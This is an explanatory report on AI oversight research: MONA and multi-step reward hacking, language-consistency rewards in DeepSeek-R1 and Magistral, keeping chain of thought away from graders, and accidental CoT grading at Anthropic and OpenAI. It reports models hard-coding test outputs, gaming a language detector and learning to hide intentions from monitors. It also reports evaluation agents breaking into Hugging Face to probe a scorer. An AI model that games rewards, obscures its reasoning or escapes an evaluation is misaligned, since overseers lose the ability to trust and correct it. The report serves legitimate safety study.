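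A human overseer can unintentionally let expected outcomes influence their approval. Lindner and Filan discussed an argument about this that the researcher Richard Ngo made in 2020. Suppose an AI writes the first paragraph of a book and the overseer imagines how the rest will go. If they foresee a bestseller but not that it will sell by manipulating readers, they approve the paragraph, and training rewards the first step of the manipulation. Filan added that the danger arises when overseers foresee the good result but not the bad way of reaching it. Overseers who foresee nothing are safe because they have no reason to approve, and those who foresee everything are also safe. Lindner agreed, but thought this dangerous combination was uncommon and training was unlikely to find it, since the first step would have to look good to the overseer and also happen to set up a hack.

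Filan's more worrying case was an agent that hands the work to something else, such as another program or a company. An overseer can correctly predict that a profit-seeking company will make a profit without knowing how it will do so. Lindner agreed that this is a key problem in designing approval and said the team had no general answer.

### Limitations in the paper

MONA does not prevent reward hacks within a single step. In the test-writing environment, the agent sometimes wrote a program that hard-coded the expected output for every test input, which earned reward under both methods. The researchers discouraged such programs by penalising long code. They argued that hacks within one step are easier to catch because the agent has fewer ways to mislead the overseer, and advised developers to use the largest step they can judge accurately. Steps that are too long give the agent room for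 a dangerous hack within one of them.

Farquhar and colleagues also expected MONA to earn less observed reward, almost by definition, since ordinary reinforcement learning maximises that reward and MONA doesn't. Their example was move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Few human experts would have approved of the move in advance, so a version of AlphaGo trained with MONA would probably not have learned it.

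A shorter horizon doesn't always make an agent weaker or safer, and the paper proves this with a small counterexample. In Lindner's version, an agent chooses between two paths with these rewards.

| Path | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 1 | −10 | 100 | 91 |
| Lower | −1 | 10 | −100 | −91 |

An agent that looks one step ahead takes the upper path, because 1 is higher than −1. An agent that looks two steps ahead takes the lower path, because 9 is higher than −9, and one that looks all three steps ahead takes the upper path again. The one-step agent gets the best result by luck. Another agent could reach a harmful plan in the same way, if the plan's first step happened to look good. The researchers thought this much less dangerous than training that actively searches for such plans, but this possibility prevented them from proving that MONA excludes any class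 of hacks.

The evidence also comes from artificial environments, which the team built to bring out reward hacking. Another environment, a multi-agent auction, gave inconclusive results. In the June 2025 interview, Lindner said that the project had not produced the realistic demonstrations he had hoped for. When it began, language models were too weak as agents for multi-step reinforcement learning to work well, with or without MONA. He expected more realistic tests to be much easier by the time of the interview, and they were the follow-up he most wanted to see.

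### A reproduction from 2026

Heath (2026), an independent researcher, repackaged the published code for the grid game in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* and replaced the artificial expert with approval learned from examples, which is closer to what a developer would have. The paper is dated 31 March 2026 and has not been peer reviewed.

| Measure | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA, expert approval | MONA, best learned approval |
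|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 91.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Intended behaviour | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |

The figures for ordinary reinforcement learning and expert approval come from data the original team released, so they confirm what that data contains but don't independently replicate the training. They also may not be averages. In the neural-network experiment that produced them, two of the team's three ordinary training runs learned the hack, and the team plotted the run with the highest observed reward.

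The last column is new and hard to interpret. The agent trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so it could barely push a box into a hole and had little chance to block the camera first. Heath makes the same point and notes that most of the results come from single runs. The learned approval was also a score for intended behaviour minus a score for hacking, so whoever built it had to know what the hack looked like. MONA's main attraction is that the overseer doesn't need to know this. The pilot therefore provides little evidence about whether MONA can prevent unknown hacks with realistic approval, or how much performance it would lose.

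### Whether approval can train a competitive agent

The main practical objection to MONA is that approval may be too weak a signal. An agent trained on approval learns whether an overseer expected its plan to work, rather than whether the plan actually worked, so it may learn actions that sound sensible but get nothing done. A reader raised this with the researchers when the paper came out, and asked why companies weren't already using the method if it worked well.

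Shah answered the first point with the example of booking a restaurant table. An inattentive overseer might approve clicking the menu when the agent should have clicked the booking link. At the next step, the overseer can see that the agent is on the wrong page and approve going back. The agent would waste some clicks, but it could still book the table. Shah also suggested showing the overseer the immediate effect of each action, which should prevent many simple errors. On the second point, he declined to speculate publicly about companies, but said that no AI developer was so efficient that he couldn't suggest improvements.

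The researchers reply more broadly that people can recognise good ideas they wouldn't have had. Lindner told Filan that he often reads a student's research proposal and thinks it's excellent, though he wouldn't have come up with it. An agent that learns from such judgements could become a better researcher than its overseer. The paper gives some mathematical support for this. If the approval for an action equals the reward an expert could expect to earn after taking it, the MONA agent does at least as well as the expert. If the approval equals what the best possible agent could expect to earn, MONA finds the best possible strategy. But both results assume exact ratings and perfect training, and nobody has the ratings needed for the second.

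Filan, who follows computer Go, doubted that training on approval would clearly have ruled out move 37. Commentators found the move strange but took it seriously, and a panel of strong players might have approved it. He thought an overseer would find some of the openings that Go programs discovered harder to accept, because their value becomes clear only after about ten more moves. He proposed training a Go program on the approval of a good amateur and measuring how far it surpassed the amateur. Lindner called this a great experiment. It would quantify the objection, since the strength of Go programs is easy to measure.

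Approval is also expensive because MONA needs a judgement at every step, whereas an outcome reward can be an automatic check at the end of a task. Lindner thought that producing this feedback would probably cost more than MONA saves in computation, although he had also seen the feedback help agents find good first steps sooner. He did not claim that MONA could match the best agents from outcome-based training, but he hoped it could produce agents good enough to automate alignment research, for example. Leike had thought a large performance tax might be tolerable for that kind of use.

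The objection is still largely untested. The language-model environments each had only two steps, and in the loan environment the agent could repeat nearly all the relevant facts in its summary, so it lost little by not planning ahead. A coding agent that works for hours on a large program would depend much more on early decisions whose value is hard to judge at the time.

### From the paper to the July 2026 summary

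Farquhar and colleagues released the paper on 22 January 2025, and it appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning that July. They described MONA as probably unnecessary for current systems and recommended monitoring more for reward hacking first, then using MONA for later systems whose reward hacking developers could no longer reliably detect or fix.

In the online discussion that followed the release, Shah gave a similar reason. He expected that MONA would often reduce observed reward, and he wrote, "Currently there isn't much serious reward hacking going on". Multi-step hacks were rarer still, so he told developers they probably didn't want to use MONA. He also said that the core team had moved on to other things for various reasons and would not pursue more realistic tests soon, though he hoped others would.

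Shah's explanation is unusually direct evidence about why a method went unused, because he helped design MONA and worked at the company best placed to adopt it. His reason was that the method had a drawback and no present benefit. But he was speaking for himself in a discussion thread, and he didn't describe any decision by Google DeepMind about its Gemini models.

Part of MONA was already in common use. Developers often train chatbots on human feedback, in which people rate single responses and the model learns to write responses that rate highly. Each response is a single step, and the rating is a form of approval. Lindner told Filan that this training is "kind of MONA already". A developer that trains a chatbot this way accepts the same limit on planning, but doesn't give up a longer horizon to do so. Developers face that choice when they train an agent on a task that takes hours. Lindner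 gave the example of letting a research agent work for an hour and rating its approach, instead of waiting a day and scoring the result.

The team's latest public account, *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026), covers nearly two years of work. It lists MONA as an "alternative strategy" that the team had explored, alongside efforts to make overseers more capable. It repeats the argument that MONA removes the incentive for multi-step hacks while still letting the agent learn long plans that the overseer understands. It doesn't mention any use in production, further experiments or plans to resume the work. Shah and Farquhar write that most of the effort on overseeing stronger models now goes into debate, in which AI systems argue over an answer to help a judge.

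The summary doesn't mention production use of MONA, which is stronger evidence that Google DeepMind doesn't use the method in production than the same omission from a system card would be. The team now puts more emphasis on getting its work into production, and the summary names examples, including monitors on agents that Google uses internally and tools that read a model's internal activity to detect misuse. Both of its writers worked on MONA, so they would have known about a deployment in Gemini and had good reason to mention it. This evidence is still weaker than a statement that Google DeepMind does not use the method, and it doesn't cover training that uses short horizons for other reasons.

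### Serious reward hacking in 2026

Shah's reason was about conditions in early 2025, which have since changed. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to want to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. The attack was serious and took many steps.

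The attack took place in an evaluation, so it doesn't prove that OpenAI's training had rewarded such behaviour. If the agents learned to investigate scorers because doing so raised their final reward in training, MONA would remove that incentive, as long as the overseer didn't approve of the early steps. If they picked up the habit some other way, changing the horizon might not have helped. The MONA paper says that the method doesn't directly address models that learn the wrong goal from a sound reward.

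OpenAI contained the agents and paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, which it announced in August. It does not appear to have announced a move to shorter horizons or approval-based rewards. Google DeepMind's summary came out in the same month as the attack, too early to show how the company responded. As of October 2026, the company appears to have made no later statement about MONA.

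The paper set a stricter standard for using MONA than Shah's comment did, reserving it mainly for hacks that developers can't detect or fix. The July attack is a borderline case by that standard. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, but only on 20 July, a week after it ended and four days after Hugging Face made it public. A developer could reasonably conclude that it needs better monitoring, which the paper recommends trying first.

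The scarcity of serious reward hacking can therefore no longer explain why developers have not reported using MONA. The remaining possible explanations include the lower observed reward, the work of judging every step, and the lack of a realistic demonstration, which nobody on the original team was still working to provide.

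## The language-consistency reward in DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model trained with a reward for keeping its chain of thought in one language. DeepSeek reported that the reward slightly lowered performance, and said it used the reward because people prefer to read such text. R1 is therefore a confirmed case of a developer using a readability measure in a released model despite a measured loss, though oversight doesn't seem to have played a part in the decision.

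### Mixed languages in R1-Zero

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe two models in *DeepSeek-R1*. They trained the first, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to a network that had only learned to predict text. They rewarded it for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer between the right tags. They did not constrain the content of the reasoning, because they suspected that human ways of reasoning might hold the model back.

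During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American maths competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its chain of thought was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single response. Guo and colleagues suggest that the mixing came from the base model's training data, which was mostly in those two languages. The reward did not discourage this, because a correct solution earned the same amount in one language or two.

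### Counting words

For R1, DeepSeek added a third term to the reward:

language reward = words in the target language ÷ all words in the chain of thought

Suppose the target language is English and the model writes:

> We need the total cost, 所以 multiply price by 数量.

The Chinese words mean "so" and "quantity". Eight of the ten words are English, so the language reward is 0.8. (Chinese doesn't put spaces between words, so the result depends on how a program splits the text. If it counted each character as a word, the reward would be 8 ÷ 12, or about 0.67.)

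DeepSeek added this number directly to the rest of the reward. The totals below assume that a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns 0, and they leave out the reward for tags.

| Chain of thought | Answer | Accuracy reward | Language reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All English | correct | 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Mixed, as above | correct | 1 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| All English | wrong | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
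| Mixed, as above | wrong | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

A correct answer in mixed languages still earns more reward than a wrong one entirely in English. On average, though, using only English earns more unless mixing languages raises the chance of a correct answer by over 20 percentage points. If mixing raised that chance by 5 points, the reward would still train the model to stop, which can reduce its accuracy.

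The pressure can be stronger than the table suggests. DeepSeek's training algorithm samples 16 answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If all 16 answers are correct, 15 are entirely in English, and one contains some Chinese, the mixed answer gets a training signal of about −3.9. The signal is the same whether one word in a thousand is Chinese or half of them are, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap. On questions that the model always gets right, the language reward can therefore determine almost all of the training signal. When some of the answers are wrong, accuracy usually matters more.

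The language reward also takes very little compute. DeepSeek avoided using neural networks to score reasoning tasks, partly because a model in training can learn to exploit them, and the language reward doesn't need one because it is calculated by counting words.

### Where the reward sits in training

R1 went through four stages after the base model:

1. DeepSeek trained the model on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational, readable style. This is the cold start.
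2. In the first stage of reinforcement learning, it added the language reward on both reasoning and other tasks.
3. It sampled new answers from the resulting model, selected among them, and trained on these together with material such as writing tasks.
4. In a second stage of reinforcement learning, it combined the rewards for reasoning, general helpfulness and safety with the language reward. This stage took 1,700 steps.

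The language reward was thus part of both reinforcement learning stages of the released model, according to the developer's paper. This is the strongest of the four levels of evidence. The model was also widely used. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported 10.9 million downloads by the time *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the paper later in 2025.

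### The measured loss

DeepSeek ran an ablation to measure how the language reward affected accuracy, training a 7-billion-parameter model with and without the reward. The model had received the same cold-start data as R1 and also began to mix languages during reinforcement learning. Training ran for about 5,000 steps.

| Measure | Effect of the language reward |
|---|---|
| Share of words in the target language | stayed stable, but gradually fell without the reward |
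| AIME (maths) | comparable with and without the reward |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | slight drop |

Guo and colleagues graphed these results and described them in words, but gave no figure for the loss. The scale of the LiveCodeBench graph runs from 38% to 50%, so the gap can't have been much more than 12 percentage points at any time, and "slight" suggests it was much smaller. The scale for language starts at 86%, so even the model without the reward wrote roughly six words in seven in the target language.

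The ablation fairly measures how much the language reward reduces accuracy, but only for the small model. DeepSeek has not published a version of R1 trained without the reward. Each graph also has only one curve with the reward and one without, so chance could account for part of a small gap.

The paper's scores for R1 at different stages show how much else was going on. All are percentages.

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | After cold start | After first reinforcement learning stage | R1 |
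|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese maths olympiad) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 65.9 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 83.3 |

R1 finished 9.3 points below R1-Zero on the Chinese olympiad and 4.3 points below it on GPQA. The big drop came at the cold start, before the language reward applied, and Guo and colleagues attribute the fall in reasoning to the small size of the cold-start dataset. Scores then rose during the first stage that used the language reward, though these figures can't show whether they would have risen further without it. On programming, where the small model lost a little accuracy, R1 was far ahead of R1-Zero because of the rest of its training.

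Other evidence suggests that mixing languages may not help. *Logic-RL* (2025) compared the rewards for answers containing different words and concluded that language mixing significantly decreases reasoning ability. However, a model may switch languages more often when it is already stuck, so mixing could be associated with wrong answers without causing them. DeepSeek's ablation avoids this problem because it changes the training, so it is stronger evidence on whether a language reward lowers accuracy.

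### Readers' preference

Guo and colleagues accept the loss because "this reward aligns with human preferences, making it more readable". They do not give monitoring the model, catching errors or detecting bad intentions as reasons for the reward. The paper's ethics statement covers jailbreaks, misuse through further training, safety tests and a risk control system, but does not mention reading the chain of thought.

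The DeepSeek-R1 paper comes closest to an oversight argument when it discusses the reward for putting reasoning inside tags. It describes marking off the reasoning as "enhancing interpretability and facilitating subsequent analysis". The same point could be made about the language-consistency reward, but the paper doesn't make it.

Users' preference for readable output is also enough to explain why DeepSeek used the reward. R1 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it, run it and read its whole chain of thought. A switch into Chinese halfway through an English solution looks like a fault in the product, so DeepSeek had a commercial reason to fix it, and the accuracy loss it measured was small. Checkability training reduced accuracy much more, and nothing in its results suggested that users would like the model better.

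### What a single language leaves open

The language reward improves one part of legibility but does not check whether the reasoning is sound or faithful. A circular argument written in English would earn the full reward, as would a page of random English words or the loan summaries in the MONA study that hinted at nationality through their tone.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) evaluates faithfulness separately from performance and consistency.

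The benefit for automated oversight is probably even smaller. Mixing English and Chinese is a much bigger obstacle for a person than for a language model monitoring another model's reasoning, since the monitor can usually read both. The language reward acts directly on the chain of thought, which risks teaching a model to hide its intentions. But the reward is based on counting words, so the model has little reason to hide a plan it can describe in plain English.

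The reward didn't fully eliminate language mixing either. Guo and colleagues write that R1 may reason and reply in English when the question is in a language other than Chinese or English. Nature Asia's summary of the peer-reviewed paper also notes that the model sometimes mixes languages and that DeepSeek has optimised it only for Chinese and English.

### Later DeepSeek models

DeepSeek kept the reward for at least most of 2025. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (December 2025) lists a language consistency reward for reasoning and agent tasks, along with a reward for correct results and a length penalty. The paper lists the language consistency reward without giving a reason for it or a new measurement of the accuracy loss.

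The same report describes another way to limit language mixing. When the model generates answers for training, DeepSeek uses top-p sampling, which excludes the least likely next tokens. It then applies the same exclusions when it updates the model. DeepSeek found that this combination "effectively preserves language consistency". If some of the stray foreign words are unlikely tokens picked by chance, excluding them would remove a source of mixing without a reward on the chain of thought. The report gives no figures on how much mixing the combination prevents.

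In April 2026, DeepSeek released V4, which has a different training process. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek trains separate expert models for areas such as maths, coding and agent tasks, each with rewards suited to its area, then trains a single model to imitate all of them. The paper's overview of this process doesn't mention a language reward, but that is weak evidence that DeepSeek dropped it. A reward used on the experts could also affect the final model, which learns from their outputs.

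### Mistral's version

The French developer Mistral adopted a similar reward for Magistral, its first family of reasoning models, in June 2025. *Magistral* (2025) reports that early versions mixed English, Chinese and Russian words. The text was coherent, but Mistral, like DeepSeek, was thinking of its users and considered the mixing "undesirable from a user perspective".

Mistral wanted the model to reason in the user's language. It translated 10% of its English training problems into six other languages. After stripping out formulas and code, it used a small fastText classifier to identify the language of the problem, the reasoning and the answer. If all three matched, the model earned a bonus of 0.1, compared with 0.9 for a correct answer. Mixing languages would therefore increase the model's expected reward only if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than about 11 percentage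 points (0.1 ÷ 0.9).

Unlike DeepSeek's word count, the bonus is all or nothing, so a small lapse may not reduce it. The ten-word passage above would lose 0.2 under DeepSeek's reward, but a classifier might well label it English, and the passage would then earn the full bonus.

Mistral says its changes maintained performance on reasoning tasks, but the paper's ablations cover other parts of the training. The closest measurement is a test on translated AIME problems. Magistral Medium got 73.6% right in English, 69.3% in Spanish and 63.7% in Chinese, with French, German, Italian and Russian in between. Mistral says restricting the language of reasoning might explain the gap of 4.3 to 9.9 points, but also that the base model had a roughly similar gap. The language reward may therefore account for little of it. A direct test would be to let the same model reason in English about the Chinese problems.

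Reasoning in the user's language can make oversight harder. A Thai user may want the reasoning in Thai, while a safety reviewer in Paris would probably prefer French or English. A developer that wanted the chain of thought mainly for its own reviewers would have reason to use one language for all users.

### Filtering at Qwen

Alibaba's Qwen team filtered the cold-start training data for its Qwen3 models, removing example answers that mixed languages inappropriately, contained guesswork, or gave reasoning that contradicted their summary. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) mentions no language reward in its account of reinforcement learning for reasoning. A later training stage scored more than 20 kinds of task by separate criteria, which could have included one for language.

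In DeepSeek's ablation, the small model had the same readable cold-start data as R1 and still drifted towards mixed language, which suggests that clean examples alone may not be enough to prevent it. The drift was gradual over thousands of steps, however, whereas the largest Qwen3 model's reasoning stage took only 170. Steps differ in size between developers, so the comparison is rough, but a shorter run gives language mixing less time to develop, and Qwen may have had less need for a language-consistency reward.

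### Passing the language check

Academic work on smaller models shows how a language reward can fail. *Think Natively* (2025) compared its own system, M-Thinker, with a baseline that used a reward modelled on Mistral's. M-Thinker added a stricter language requirement and a reward for reasoning that is similar across languages. The paper reported that M-Thinker almost overcame the trade-off between language consistency and accuracy.

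*Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) later found that M-Thinker's reasoning was often low-quality text containing many Chinese and English words. One sample repeats a few words of Thai, fragments of English and broken formulas over several lines. The language detector classified each response as a whole, so the model could include enough Thai to pass while relying on its stronger English and Chinese for the other rewards. This reward hacking means a high language-consistency score can overstate how readable the reasoning is.

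DeepSeek's word count would be harder to game in this way, because every foreign word lowers the reward. Meaningless text written entirely in Thai would still receive the full reward.

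## Keeping the chain of thought out of the reward

DeepSeek and Mistral directly rewarded the chain of thought for staying in one language. OpenAI, by contrast, now recommends withholding the chain of thought entirely from the automated graders used in reinforcement learning. The model then has less incentive to make its reasoning look acceptable, which keeps the reasoning more useful to a monitor, but the developer gives up a training signal that might improve the model in the short run. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that reasoning reached their graders by accident, and those disclosures are some of the best evidence that both companies normally try to keep it out.

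### What the grader reads

An attempt at a task consists of a chain of thought, sometimes a series of actions such as running code, and a final output. A developer that follows the practice removes the first of these from what the grader reads:

- reasoning visible: score = grader(task, chain of thought, actions, output)
- reasoning hidden: score = grader(task, actions, output)

Training still changes the chain of thought when the grader can't see it, because reasoning that leads to good results becomes more common, but the model isn't rewarded for how the reasoning reads. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, compares reasoning trained this way to the network's internal activity, which training shapes only through its effect on the answer. The chain of thought can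 therefore contain things the developer penalises in the output, such as an intention to misbehave.

"Chain of Thought Monitorability" gives two reasons to expect useful information in a model's chain of thought. The first is necessity. In a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, information moves from earlier layers to later ones and can return to an early layer only through text the model has already written. A long enough series of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the chain of thought. The second is propensity, meaning that models often think out loud even when they don't need to. Some have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in their task.

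Grading the reasoning is probably a greater threat to a model's propensity to reason in text than to its need to do so. The model can leave out whatever lowers its score if it could solve the problem without that text, but it can't simply stop writing text it needs.

### The monitorability tax

A developer that hides the chain of thought from its graders can't penalize cheating or faulty methods that only the reasoning reveals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a coding model cheats in 30 of 1,000 attempts, and that the cheating is explicit in the chain of thought every time but visible in the code in only 10. A grader that reads only the code withholds reward from those 10 and rewards the other 20, so training reinforces some of the cheating. A grader that also read the reasoning could withhold reward from all 30. It could also mark down a faulty method that happened to produce the right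 answer.

In March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI argued for accepting the loss in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, because penalising bad thoughts can hide them without ending the behaviour. They used the term "monitorability tax" for what a developer gives up by not putting strong pressure on the chain of thought.

A developer can still have a monitor read the reasoning and use what it finds to fix a flawed test or a badly designed task. Korbak and colleagues point out, however, that a developer who keeps patching the problems a monitor finds over several training runs may gradually select for models whose problems the monitor misses.

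No frontier developer appears to have published how much performance a released model lost because its reasoning was hidden from the graders. The loss would be hard to measure fairly, since the developer would have to train the same model again with the reasoning visible to the graders, then find a way to check whether any improvement in behaviour was real.

The tax can also be extra computation. In *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025), Guan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a smaller model that reasons for longer could match the capability of a larger one that reasons briefly. The smaller model's reasoning is easier to monitor, but it uses more computation in total. As a hypothetical example, if both models solve 80% of a set of tasks, but the larger one uses 100 units of computation and the smaller one 140, the monitorability tax is 40%. Leike preferred to express performance taxes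 in much the same way.

To calculate the tax, a developer needs a measure of monitorability as well as one of capability. In April 2026, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released most of the datasets they use and code for a measure called g-mean². In its simplest form it is

g-mean² = share of bad cases that the monitor flags × share of harmless cases that it leaves alone

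A monitor that flags 80% of bad cases and 10% of harmless ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25.

Running the monitors also costs money, but OpenAI would have to run monitors of some kind whatever it let its graders see. OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that its expanded monitoring system adds 20% to the inference compute it monitors, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). That system also inspects the network's internal activity and the model's actions, so only part of the 20% goes to reading the chain of thought.

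### Developers' policies

OpenAI has the clearest public policy. On 28 September 2026 it published guidelines for reinforcement learning in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, describing them as best practices that reflect what it has learned so far. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* reports that, under one of these guidelines, automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that models don't learn to evade chain-of-thought monitoring. The guidelines do not apply to deployment.

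A guideline about what developers should do is weaker evidence than a statement that every OpenAI grader works this way. But OpenAI has also built a system that detects training on the chain of thought, scanned its earlier training runs with it, and treated the cases it found as accidents. That would make little sense if its graders normally read the reasoning. In November 2026, OpenAI added in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment. Together, this is good evidence that OpenAI has adopted the practice, and OpenAI gives oversight as the reason.

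Anthropic's position has to be inferred from its disclosures. When it trained Claude Opus 4, it seems not to have decided whether to keep the chain of thought away from graders. It later described exposing newer models' reasoning to graders as a technical error, so by then it evidently meant to avoid this. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, covers both periods. Redwood notes that Anthropic's risk report doesn't rely much on being able to monitor the chain of thought, and concludes that preserving this ability wasn't a top priority for the company.

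Google DeepMind does not appear to have said publicly whether the graders for its Gemini models see the reasoning. Shah and Farquhar report a "tentative industry consensus" that the chain of thought is important, and say that their team's research helps companies preserve its transparency for longer. That research includes *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025), in which a language model rates whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether it contains everything needed to reach the output. A developer could run this test before and after a change in training to see whether the change lowered the ratings. The test measures how readable the reasoning is by default, and Emmons and colleagues say it can't replace tests against models that deliberately try to evade a monitor. These sources show continued research at Google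 DeepMind, the third of the four levels of evidence, but they don't show what the Gemini teams do.

The companies have also endorsed a weaker norm through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. The forum's *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends that developers "prefer not to train CoTs to 'look nice.'" It adds that other considerations may override this preference, so a member could grade some reasoning without breaking the norm.

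The brief also declines to recommend that companies publish their models' reasoning, because public scrutiny would create pressure to tidy it up. Korbak and colleagues saw the same danger and made no recommendation either way. If companies withhold the raw reasoning for this reason, outsiders have to rely more on the developers' own tests.

### Reasoning that reached graders by accident

Large training runs combine many environments (sets of tasks, each with its own grader), and different teams may build them. A single misconfigured environment can pass the chain of thought to a grader. Redwood Research's two accounts describe the following cases.

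| Model | Cause | Share of training affected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | unclear priorities at Anthropic | no figure given |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | an early technical error, mostly near the end of training | under 0.01% of samples |
| Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | a later technical error | about 8% of episodes |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | graders had access to the reasoning | 1.5% of attempts |

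Anthropic disclosed the smaller Opus 4.6 error in that model's system card and the larger error in a risk update on Mythos. The larger error affected only computer use through a graphical interface, office tasks and a small set of science and engineering environments, according to a passage that a reader quotes in the comments on Redwood Research's article.

Redwood thought the 8% error should have been easy to find. Someone who read the exact text that graders received in 100 random attempts would have had a more than 99.9% chance (1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰) of seeing at least one exposed chain of thought. The chance would have been about 78% for the 1.5% share at OpenAI, but under 1% for the smaller Opus 4.6 error, so a developer also needs automated checks. For example, Redwood suggests altering the chain of thought in a sample of attempts, leaving everything else unchanged, and seeing whether the score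 changes.

Redwood guessed that Anthropic would have needed a few person-hours to notice the larger error, and a couple of person-weeks to set up a process that caught such errors fairly reliably. Redwood made these guesses without having seen Anthropic's codebase. If they are roughly right, this technique costs very little to develop compared with training a frontier model, and expense can't explain the lapses.

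In the same article, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its own models' reasoning clear of such pressure. OpenAI disclosed its errors later.

### Whether the accidents did any harm

OpenAI investigated the effect on its models and concluded that the training was unlikely to have done much damage. Redwood saw an early draft of that investigation and assessed it in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. OpenAI's conclusion rests mainly on two findings:

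- The affected graders gave similar scores whether or not they could see the reasoning.
- The models' monitorability score stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and again found no effect on the score, but it didn't repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Redwood Research mostly agreed with the conclusion. The findings rule out a large, obvious effect, but not a small effect on something rare. Suppose a model makes a million attempts and graders see the reasoning in 1.5% of them, or 15,000. If the model mentions a worrying goal in 0.1% of those, the graders see 15 mentions. (Redwood's calculation for this scenario gives a figure ten times too high.) If graders marked down only those 15 attempts, the model might learn not to mention the goal, while a score based on its behaviour across many ordinary tests stayed the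 same.

Whether 15 attempts in a million could matter depends on how many attempts there were in total, and OpenAI hasn't published that because it is commercially sensitive. Redwood estimated an upper limit for the training signal instead. Two graders with slightly different instructions might naturally disagree about 3% of the time, so OpenAI's comparison couldn't exclude the possibility that seeing the reasoning changed 1% of scores. If the whole run involved ten trillion tokens, which is Redwood's guess, then as many as

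1% × 1.5% × 10 trillion = 1.5 billion tokens

could have received a score that depended on the reasoning. That may be more reinforcement learning than almost any published experiment has used to study how quickly monitorability declines.

OpenAI partly answered this with experiments that deliberately rewarded particular features of the chain of thought, such as sounding confident. All but one of the experiments did this on more samples than the accident had affected in any released model, and the features didn't change substantially. Redwood found this compelling for the features tested, but was less sure about rare admissions of bad intentions, which might respond to training at a different speed.

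Redwood's reviewer judged that OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the accident had raised, and put the chance that the models had learned to suppress mentions of something like power-seeking at perhaps 3%. If they had, their reasoning would probably still reveal an immediate plan to do something harmful. OpenAI would mostly lose early evidence about the models' goals.

Some of OpenAI's reassurances rest on evidence it didn't share, and Redwood wrote that the post would not convince someone who assumed OpenAI had reported selectively. OpenAI did add answers to Redwood's most important questions before publishing. Redwood's article cites no comparable measurement of the impact of Anthropic's errors, which affected a larger share of training.

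### When rewarding the reasoning may be safe

Rewarding the chain of thought has made it less monitorable in some experiments but not in others. In *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* (Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind tried to explain why the results differ. They split the reward into a part that depends only on the final output and a part that depends only on the text of the reasoning, and asked whether a model can earn both while honestly describing what it is doing.

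| Relation between the two rewards | Meaning | Example | Predicted effect on monitorability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | text that scores well pushes the model towards reasoning that improves the output | a reward for logically sound steps | improves |
| Orthogonal | the model can describe its reasoning accurately and still earn both | a reward for writing in capitals | none |
| In conflict | text that scores well can't describe the reasoning that the output reward calls for | a severe length limit on a task with many steps | falls |

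The language-consistency reward in DeepSeek-R1 would normally count as orthogonal, because a model can describe almost any plan in one language. A length penalty, however, can make reasoning harder to monitor. In one of the experiments, a model tracking a series of coin flips abbreviated so heavily under such a penalty that a reader could no longer be sure what it was reasoning about. Developers use length penalties to save money, and DeepSeek-V3.2 had one. By this account, its effect on monitorability would depend on how much necessary reasoning it removed.

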